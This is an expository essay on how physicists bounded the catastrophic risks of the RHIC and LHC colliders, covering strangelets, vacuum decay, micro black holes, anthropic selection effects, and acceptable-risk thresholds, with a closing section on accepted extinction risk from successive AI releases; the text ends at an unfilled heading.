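Bethe and his colleagues checked the wartime work on atmospheric ignition in secret. Physicists who assessed particle colliders half a century later published their arguments and numbers, which allowed outsiders to find mistakes in them. Most of the worry was about two machines. RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008 and reaches much higher energies.

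The alarm began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed the black holes but brought up strangelets, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the disaster scenarios. One was Wilczek, whom Johnson calls "the inadvertent rabble-rouser" in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). By the end of September the panel had reported that there was no reason to delay the collider.

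### What people feared

Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If our vacuum is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. This change, called vacuum decay, would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The strangelet scenario concerns strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter. The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain the heavier strange quark, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged lump of it, or strangelet, would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion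 colliders destroy our planet?*, estimate that this could reduce the Earth to a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and remain in the collider wall, where it would behave like an unusual atom and do no harm.

The third fear was that a collision would squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a microscopic black hole, which might then swallow the Earth.

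Kent lists five conditions for a strangelet disaster. Physicists particularly doubt the first three: that strange matter is stable, that negatively charged lumps of it are stable, and that the collider can make one. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised report by the panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives three reasons for doubt. Nobody has found strange matter, despite vigorous searches. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds in it, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would leave it positively charged. And a collision is far too hot for such a fragile object to form easily, a difficulty that the panel, repeating an earlier comparison, likens to making an ice cube in a furnace.

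They also estimated how rarely a collision would produce a dangerous lump. In experiments at a lower energy, each extra proton or neutron made a clump about fifty times rarer, and the panel took each strange quark to make it another five times rarer. Clumps of two particles appear in roughly every collision. A dangerous strangelet with the weight of twenty such particles and 22 strange quarks would therefore appear in about

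0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

of collisions. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That is a reported probability, and it depends on the model still working in conditions where nobody had tried it. The panel was less reassuring about the last condition, a runaway reaction. If somebody did make a dangerous strangelet, they knew of "no absolute barrier" to its rapid growth.

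### Nature's own experiment

Cosmic rays are fast nuclei and other particles from space, and some have far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting each other, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy worlds, we should see the results. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 against vacuum decay. They counted about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger the decay. (The count is for iron nuclei. For nuclei as heavy as gold the bound is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.)

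The argument is appealing because it hardly depends on any theory of the vacuum. It is harder to apply to strangelets, because those from cosmic rays would move much faster than those from a collider. A cosmic ray usually hits a nucleus at rest, so the products keep moving in the ray's direction, often at nearly the speed of light. RHIC's two beams travel equally fast and meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest.

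A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. For a typical dangerous one, the panel's formula gives the chance of surviving until it stops in lunar soil as

exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here v is the strangelet's speed and c is the speed of light. The chance is about 17% at 0.1c and about 3 in 10²⁴ at 0.5c. So the Moon might have survived only because every strangelet made there broke up, while RHIC might make slow ones that stay intact.

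### Two attempts to close the gap

The Brookhaven panel assumed that collisions produce strangelets at a range of speeds, so that a few of those made on the Moon would be slow. They then divided the number of lunar collisions by a million to allow for breakage. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon at RHIC's energy about 2 × 10²² times, which leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions like RHIC's. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years should be at most about

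(2 × 10¹¹) / (2 × 10¹⁶) = 1 in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on which natural collisions are considered similar enough to RHIC's. The table gives the bounds from the revised report. In it, "gold" means all of the heaviest nuclei, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper bound on the chance of disaster |
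|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 1 in 50 billion |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No useful bound |

The collisions most like RHIC's give no assurance that it is safe. The panel preferred the bound of 1 in 50 billion because they thought that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough. These judgements are reasonable, but they come from theory, and the purpose of using evidence from the Moon was to rely on theory as little as possible.

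Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, assumed the worst case, in which collisions make only slow strangelets and the Moon's survival is therefore not evidence of safety. They used the head-on collisions that occasionally happen between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made this way would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and the star would eventually be destroyed in something like a supernova. If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, an average star would contain about 10¹⁶p of them. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets caused 50% more. So p must be below about 10⁻¹⁹, which limits the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

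This safety paper has about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues point out that even one step with that chance of being wrong would be enough to overshadow the result. The 0.3% is about 150,000 times the bound of 1 in 50 million, so the possibility of error matters more than the bound unless the chance of catastrophe given an error is below about 1 in 150,000. Such a low figure is defensible for strangelets, but only on the basis of the theoretical arguments.

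Dar and colleagues also acknowledged that their method worked less well for ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment. Its beam energy was to be thirty times higher, and natural collisions become much rarer as energy rises, so the margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. The method could then show only that the risk over ten years was below about 1 in 1,000. They suggested tightening this bound by relying more on theory, for example by counting collisions between iron nuclei.

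### How the physicists described the bounds

Both groups first presented their bounds as more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent objected that this misread their result. They had shown only that an early disaster was unlikely. Their bound allows a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. At that rate, one disaster would be expected over 500 million years, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

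The panel made a similar mistake in its first report, which described Dar and colleagues' result as a hundred million times below what safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk a hundred million times larger than that result would probably destroy the Earth within five years. At the time, the panel's own lunar bounds were ten times weaker than those in the table. One was about 1 in 10,000, which the panel said left "a comfortable margin of error".

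In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses that the four eminent physicists wrote that because they were thinking about the wrong hypothesis. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

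After Kent's criticisms, the panel removed the reassuring descriptions. In its revised report, it declined to say how high a risk would be acceptable and conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Kent considers this an adequate scientific response but is troubled by how the matter was handled publicly. As he understands it, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

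Kent also made a mistake in the published version of his critique, where he doubled the panel's most conservative bound. He corrected the figure in 2015, after Johnson asked about it.

The numbers were also open to question. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) deliberately played devil's advocate. The lunar bounds would fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei made strangelets. The supernova bound would fail if a strangelet lasted long enough to stop in the matter around RHIC but decayed within a million years, because one made in space would decay before becoming part of a star. Kent also found a possible danger in positively charged strangelets. Electrical repulsion makes them harmless on Earth, but gravity could overcome it in the Sun, and one could reach the Sun if engineers reused a contaminated detector part in a space probe.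 He thought this risk was pretty small.

The panel replied that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. This is correct, since a failed bound is not evidence of danger. But it also means that the case for RHIC's safety rested mainly on the theory of strange matter, while the public had heard that cosmic rays alone were enough to show it was safe. The theory and the bounds are also not fully independent. If physicists had misunderstood how strangelets form and break up, their estimate of how many survived on the Moon could be wrong too.

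### What survivors can't see

Neither group dealt with the subtler problem of observation selection effects. Observers can exist only where no disaster has wiped them out, so their own survival is biased evidence of how often such disasters happen.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. A certain disaster strikes half of them and kills everyone on nine out of ten of those it strikes. There are then 550 planets with anyone left: 500 that escaped the disaster and 50 that survived it. If historians on those 550 planets look for traces of the disaster, only 9% will find any, although the true chance of being struck was 50%. In general, if the disaster has probability P and a struck planet survives with probability Q, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

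PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model of this kind to argue that we tend to underestimate catastrophic risks. For a disaster that nobody survives, Q is zero, so the historians find no such disaster in their past, however high P is.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this to the colliders in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They argue that the Earth's survival doesn't rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been extraordinarily lucky. RHIC had been running for five years by then, and Ord and colleagues count the earlier failure to consider this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument.

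The flaw weakened the vacuum decay argument most, because that argument relied directly on our still being here. It also weakened the lunar argument if Dar and colleagues are right that a runaway conversion would end like a supernova, since an exploding Moon would probably have left no one alive on Earth to observe it. The supernova argument was almost unaffected, because astronomers would survive the explosions of distant stars and could count them.

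Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our own luck. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and many stars have lasted more than ten billion years. Vacuum decay needs a different argument, because it would reach us at the same moment as its light. If it struck at random about once every τ years, a region of space would survive for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were a billion years, a region would be about sixty times as likely to survive the first five billion years after the Big Bang as to survive the 9.1 billion years until the Earth formed. Most observers should then live on planets that formed earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom combine this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They also take natural collisions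 to be at least a thousand times more likely than colliders to cause a disaster, so they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* finds a "fundamental error" in this correction. A strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and late are equally likely to survive any given length of time after they form, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's late formation. Kent also notes that under the panel's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters are only ten times likelier than artificial ones, which would weaken the bound a hundredfold.

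Kent's main objection seems right for strangelets and asteroids, but not for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had formed there yet. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version and apply their argument from the Earth's late formation specifically to vacuum decay. The correction probably holds there, although it depends on a model of planet formation that could be flawed.

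### Is survival evidence of safety?

Writers on existential risk use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that survivors can't see, and philosophers still disagree about what to infer from it. Suppose the minister thinks two possibilities are equally likely: a safe universe, where every planet survives, and a dangerous one, where only one in a thousand does. If she treats the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence, her probability that the universe is dangerous falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If she instead takes survival for granted, because she could not have observed anything else, it stays at 50%.

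The same choice arises over the existence of life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that although only a world with life can contain observers, this doesn't settle whether life's existence counts as evidence. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* describes a contrary use of anthropic reasoning, on which our existence doesn't favour a theory that makes life common over one that makes it rare, as long as the rare-life theory makes it very likely that at least one observer exists. If a dangerous universe is big enough, some planet will almost certainly survive by luck, so on this view we could learn little about the danger from our own survival.

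A patient who wakes up after an operation has good evidence that the surgeon was not reckless, even though she could not have observed her own death. This favours treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. But someone chose that patient before the operation, while nobody chose the Earth in advance from all the planets that might have produced observers. Neither side has an obviously decisive argument, so a safety case that relies on the Earth's survival is open to the same dispute. A case that relies on distant stars avoids it, because both sides agree that we could have observed those stars being destroyed.

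### Black holes and the LHC

The panel had dismissed black holes at RHIC by calculating the strength of gravity in a collision. On a scale where a black hole forms at 1, their generous estimate was 10⁻²², and they called anything near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But theorists were already exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes. Some theorists predicted that the LHC might produce one every second. So a confident argument lost some of its support within a few years, without anyone having made an arithmetical mistake. (The extra dimensions remain speculative.)

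In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) started by assuming that the LHC could make black holes, then gave several reasons why they would still be harmless.

They first argue that such a black hole would decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes evaporate, and although his original derivation relied on doubtful steps, other physicists have reached the same result in different ways. More generally, quantum mechanics also implies that an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

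Even if microscopic black holes didn't decay, only neutral ones could be dangerous. Most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays should make them too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones and survived. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. However, black holes lose their charge through much the same quantum physics that makes them evaporate. To be dangerous, they would need to lose their charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano know of no concrete theory in which that happens.

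Even so, Giddings and Mangano allow for stable, neutral black holes and ask how fast these would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its ordinary form to its stronger, extra-dimensional one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, long before those stars reached their present ages. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assume the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

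Ord and colleagues, who are critical of the collider reports overall, praise this structure because each argument partly compensates if the one before it fails. The arguments are not independent, but in one case the dependence helps. If physicists are wrong about the quantum theory behind evaporation, black holes probably can't lose their charge either, and then the Earth and the Sun would stop naturally produced black holes. The two arguments about growth are more vulnerable because they use the same account of how a black hole takes in matter, and a process missing from that account could undermine both.

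Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, claimed to have found such a process. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga considered ones that radiate weakly while small and more strongly as they grow. In his example, the black hole grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds, and its radiation then pushes matter away as fast as gravity pulls it in. It stays that size, converts about 17,000 tonnes of matter into radiation every year, and gives off 1,300 times as much heat as the Earth's interior. That much extra heat would barely affect a white dwarf, because it is tiny compared with the star's own. So the survival of white dwarfs, the main evidence in the last argument, would not rule out this kind of black hole.

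Plaga raised a separate objection about the smallest black holes. Giddings and Mangano set a minimum mass below which their equations are unreliable, but lighter black holes could still form. Nobody can calculate how those would behave, and they might pass through a white dwarf without stopping.

Giddings and Mangano published a critical reply, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), and Plaga answered it in an appendix to his paper. He thought they reached a different conclusion only because they started from different assumptions about what black holes are like, and he did not accuse them of any technical error.

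That makes this a dispute about models rather than calculations. Plaga's scenario needs extra dimensions of a particular kind, a non-standard theory of evaporation, suitable values for the unknown quantities, and a black hole slow enough for the Earth to capture. Giddings and Mangano calculate that most black holes made at the LHC would escape the Earth's gravity. The combination seems very improbable. But Plaga does show that an object could be catastrophic for the Earth and harmless to a star, which the argument from white dwarfs had not allowed for.

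### What years of running add

Neither collider has destroyed the Earth, but that record is weak evidence against small risks. Twenty-five years without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 11%. Anyone who thinks our survival is no evidence of safety would reject even that limit. A slow disaster could also be under way already. Dar and colleagues considered strangelets that might take up to a billion years to consume the planet.

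The record is more useful against Plaga's example, which would develop in milliseconds. He notes that such a black hole near the surface would release the energy of a large hydrogen bomb every second, and that the damage might stay local. If it did, people in other countries would survive to report it, so the selection effect can't explain why Geneva hasn't been destroyed.

Detector results are better evidence than survival because they can test the theories behind a disaster without requiring anyone to survive one. No experiment at the LHC has reported a black hole, although some theories predicted one every second. Positive strangelets, which are harmless, should be much easier to make than the dangerous negative ones because they need fewer strange quarks, so a collider that could make negative strangelets should make many more positive ones. Before RHIC started, searches at Brookhaven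 and CERN had found neither kind, with limits as low as one in a billion collisions. The panel acknowledged that this could not show RHIC to be safe, since that limit would still allow 200 strangelets in RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Kent thought the laboratory could almost certainly have lowered its bounds a great deal through further theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious experiments to test the new physics before the full run.

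## How improbable must a catastrophe be?

More theory and experiments could have lowered the bounds on the risk from colliders, but they could not have shown what level of risk was acceptable. The Brookhaven panel declined to answer that question in its revised report, and when Kent wrote his critique in 2003, he thought that nobody had ever seriously examined it. Until somebody states a limit, calling a catastrophe "very unlikely" doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of rain is too small to bother with, but a minister might well refuse to accept the same chance of everyone dying.

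Compton at least named a limit. If Pearl Buck reported him correctly, he would have stopped the bomb project at any risk above three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so his limit allowed

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths.

With today's population it would allow 24,000 expected deaths. Compton was working during a war that killed some 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day, so he was accepting an expected loss equal to six hours of the war. If he expected the bomb to end the fighting even a day sooner, the trade doesn't look mad. But he was also accepting the risk on behalf of people in countries that had no part in the war. Kent notes that the figure caused no controversy when Buck's article appeared in 1959.

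### Sharks and nuclear waste

Dar and colleagues used the rate of supernovae to put RHIC's risk of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over ten years. That is about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year, which few people worry about. But a catastrophe at RHIC would have killed everyone at once. Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths.

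Kent argues that a small chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. He relies on two assumptions, that society never prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain, and that each further death in a disaster is at least as bad as the one before. He then asks how many certain deaths people would accept in order to run RHIC, and guesses that most would say fewer than about ten. He is sure that no government would have authorised a collider that was bound to kill 120 members of the public.

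By Kent's reckoning, the risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, which requires a probability well below 1.6 in 10 billion. Of the bounds offered for RHIC, only the panel's most optimistic, 1 in 50 billion, was below that figure, and it still allowed for an expected one-eighth of a death.

According to Kent, *New Scientist* reported that Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent presents the remark as a warning against automatically trusting scientists chosen by an institution to defend its own experiments. De Rújula is partly right, because the bound is not an estimate, and Kent stresses that the true number of expected deaths is zero if accepted physics is right. But Dar and colleagues had offered the bound as reassurance in its own right, so it is fair to judge it as if the risk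 were that high.

Kent's next limit comes from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. That figure applied to the people most exposed, typically a group of between a few and a few hundred. Kent takes an accident to kill about five of them, so the policy tolerates 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Spreading the same number over six billion people gives

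0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent concludes that a consistent government would require the risk of global catastrophe to be far below that. The bound from supernovae is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher.

This limit also depends on waste policy being the right standard. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a collider, like a waste site, exposes people to a risk they did not choose. But Kent chose a strict policy. Governments tolerate much greater dangers on the roads, and he claims only that the collider bounds are inconsistent with some established policies.

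So far he has counted only people alive now. To include those who would never be born, he supposes that humanity could last for the billion years or so that the Earth has left, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living a hundred years. That makes

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives,

or ten million times the present population. If each of those lives counts as much as one today, the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude. He leaves out settlement of other planets, which would push the limit lower still.

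Kent supports the equal weight by citing the radiation board, which wanted people in the future to have at least as much protection as people today. This supports him less than it seems to, because the board was protecting people who will exist and might drink contaminated water, whereas an extinct species has no descendants to protect. Kent concedes that it's hard to say who bears the loss. He suggests asking instead whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. People who think it wouldn't be far worse have little reason to accept 10⁻²².

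### Would such limits stop everything?

All of these limits count deaths and ignore an experiment's possible benefits, without which no risk is worth taking. Kent thinks this objection is only partly fair. People who would refuse to run RHIC if it meant 120 deaths already know that it advances physics, so they have taken that benefit into account. He concedes more about the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because basic research may well have a greater chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, though it could also lead to unforeseen harm. Even so, benefits can justify taking a risk but don't make it negligible, and the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible.

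Other critics told Kent that limits like his would bring much of human life to a halt. He answered that regulators already work with risks of one in a million, that careful effort could push particular risks much lower, and that nobody should abandon the policy before finding actual cases where it fails. Such cases are easy to find when the limit is extremely low. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) reckons that each time he crosses a street, he has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He has in mind the wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 that helped to start the First World War. Nobody can say whether crossing a street would also fail a limit of 10⁻²², which is itself a drawback of such a limit.

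People also ski and ride motorcycles, which they wouldn't do if they cared only about living as long as possible, so perhaps humanity needn't be so careful either. Kent grants that this is arguable, but he counts lives because more people agree on their value than on any other basis for policy.

The objection Kent found most popular was that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the ones we already face. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe us out. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven therefore discussed an "asteroid test", which an artificial extinction risk passes if it is below about one in a billion a year. The supernova bound, at two in a billion, would have narrowly failed. Kent says many thoughtful people find this test reasonable, but he isn't persuaded. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years,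 yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get no sympathy for arguing that natural deaths far outnumbered the ones it caused. The asteroid risk also isn't fixed, since engineers are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

Kent seems right about this. The size of an existing danger matters only if the new project would reduce it, as research into asteroid deflection might.

### What a limit demands of the safety argument

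A limit on expected deaths also restricts how doubtful a safety argument can be. The total probability of catastrophe can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from a possible flaw. If N people are at risk and society will accept at most L expected deaths, then

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ L / N.

Ord and colleagues used this inequality to derive a ceiling of 0.15% on the LHC's residual probability. They assumed 6.5 billion people at risk, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. That limit was only an illustration, and the table shows how much the ceiling depends on it.

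| Expected deaths accepted | Highest residual probability if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 | Highest residual probability if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650,000 |

Ord and colleagues could find no plausible set of numbers that satisfied the inequality without much further argument. It is fair to ask for that argument, though some of it already exists for the LHC. A residual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million is defensible for a danger that depends on several unproven conditions. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the LHC satisfies the inequality throughout that range if society accepts 1,000 expected deaths. If society accepts ten, which is nearer to Kent's guess, the LHC satisfies it only towards the bottom of the range. Two people who agree on the physics could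 therefore disagree about whether to switch the machine on. Ord and colleagues wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to work on the missing numbers, including the acceptable death toll and the value of future generations.

The same inequality makes the complaint about impracticality stronger than Kent allowed. To meet a limit of 10⁻²², an argument with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed would need a residual probability below 10⁻¹⁸, and nobody could justify such a figure. Meeting the limit by combining arguments would take seven completely independent ones, if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the residual probability were also 1 in 1,000. The limit would therefore effectively ban any activity with a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe.

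### The mugger's arithmetic

A more general reason to distrust 10⁻²² is that it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, and philosophers have found that doing this can lead to very strange conclusions.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth about one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is then 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had given a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered more days.

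One might answer that the bigger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. Pascal makes this point earlier in the story, when the mugger is still offering money. It helps against a mugger in an alley, but less against the one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who sits in a pub and wants a pint. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and on the minute chance that an ordinary action will affect it. Kent's total of 10¹⁷ future lives relies on similar considerations.

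*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why philosophers can't easily reject such bargains. In its example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a slightly lower probability. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts her chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so refusing any single swap looks timid. But after 50,000 swaps, her chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10²¹.

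She has three options, and none is comfortable. She can approve of the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. She can be timid and turn down some swap, however large the prize. Or she can deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same trilemma arises for losses. They are especially doubtful about the most natural form of timidity there, which says that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Additional years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad as they add up. Kent relies on a similar assumption, that each further death is at least as bad as the last.

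Another way to be timid is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule is awkward for ministers because nearly any outcome can be divided into less likely ones. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year and is equally likely on any day, its chance of happening on a particular day is about one in 365 million. With a cut-off of one in 100 million, a minister should worry about the disaster but not about it happening on any particular day. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that even the repaired version fails, because any precise way of discounting small probabilities either gives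 fanatical verdicts like Pascal's or leads to circular preferences.

So philosophers have no agreed theory of such gambles. How much of the case for strict limits does that put in doubt?

Kent's figure of 120 deaths and the LHC inequality hold up fairly well against the Pascal's mugging objection. The mugger succeeds because he can keep raising the stakes, but here the stakes are limited to the number of people alive. The probabilities are not absurdly small either. The radiation board acted on a risk of one in a million a year to protect about five people, and the supernova bound is only fifty times smaller than one in a million.

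Comparing risks of this size with an ordinary pollutant gives another reason not to ignore them. Suppose a chemical gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-billion chance of dying. It will almost certainly kill somebody, and on average it will kill eight people. Now suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same risk from the experiment as from the chemical. Yet a minister who rounds one in a billion down to zero would allow the experiment but act against the chemical, because the chemical will almost certainly cause deaths.

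The limit of 10⁻²² works poorly because it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate and a population that may never exist. Häggström has some sympathy with counting future lives, but has come to regard doing so as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the people now alive are reason enough for care. The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is in between, since it concerns real people, but a minister cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one a thousand times greater.

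### Two per cent, again and again

At the other end of the scale, one suggested limit on acceptable risk is large enough to assess without exotic decision theory. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 2% chance would mean 160 million expected deaths.

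Häggström discusses the 2% as a limit on the extinction risk from continued AI development, but justifies it differently, by the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson came closer to that reasoning in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he explained that some readers had mistaken the risk he would accept for the risk he believed in. He also put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%. But he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. This is a better argument than curiosity because it weighs lives against lives, but it still needs evidence that the chance of rescue is as large as he thinks.

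Häggström declines to specify his own probability threshold, but he puts it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. A one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes seriously. But he doesn't conclude from that number alone that taking the risk is forbidden, because of the problems with Pascal-style reasoning about tiny probabilities and huge stakes.

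He takes a firmer view of repeated risks. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new AI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each competitor's models too. Separate risks add up over many decisions, as chances of error do over the steps of a long calculation. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Risk accepted each time | After 10 decisions | After 35 | After 100 |
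|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 in a million | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk over a hundred releases to 2% would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 5,000 for each.

The table assumes that each decision carries a separate risk, which often isn't true. If the doubt about RHIC was whether dangerous strangelets can exist, and they can't, then the ten-thousandth run is as safe as the first. A 2% doubt about a single fact of nature stays at 2% however many times people rely on that fact. New AI models fall between these cases. They have much in common, so the safe release of one is some evidence about the next, but developers make each generation more capable than the last, which could introduce a new danger.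 A limit on risk is of little use unless it specifies whether it applies to a single decision, a year or a whole technology, and whether each company gets its own allowance.

### Who sets the limit?

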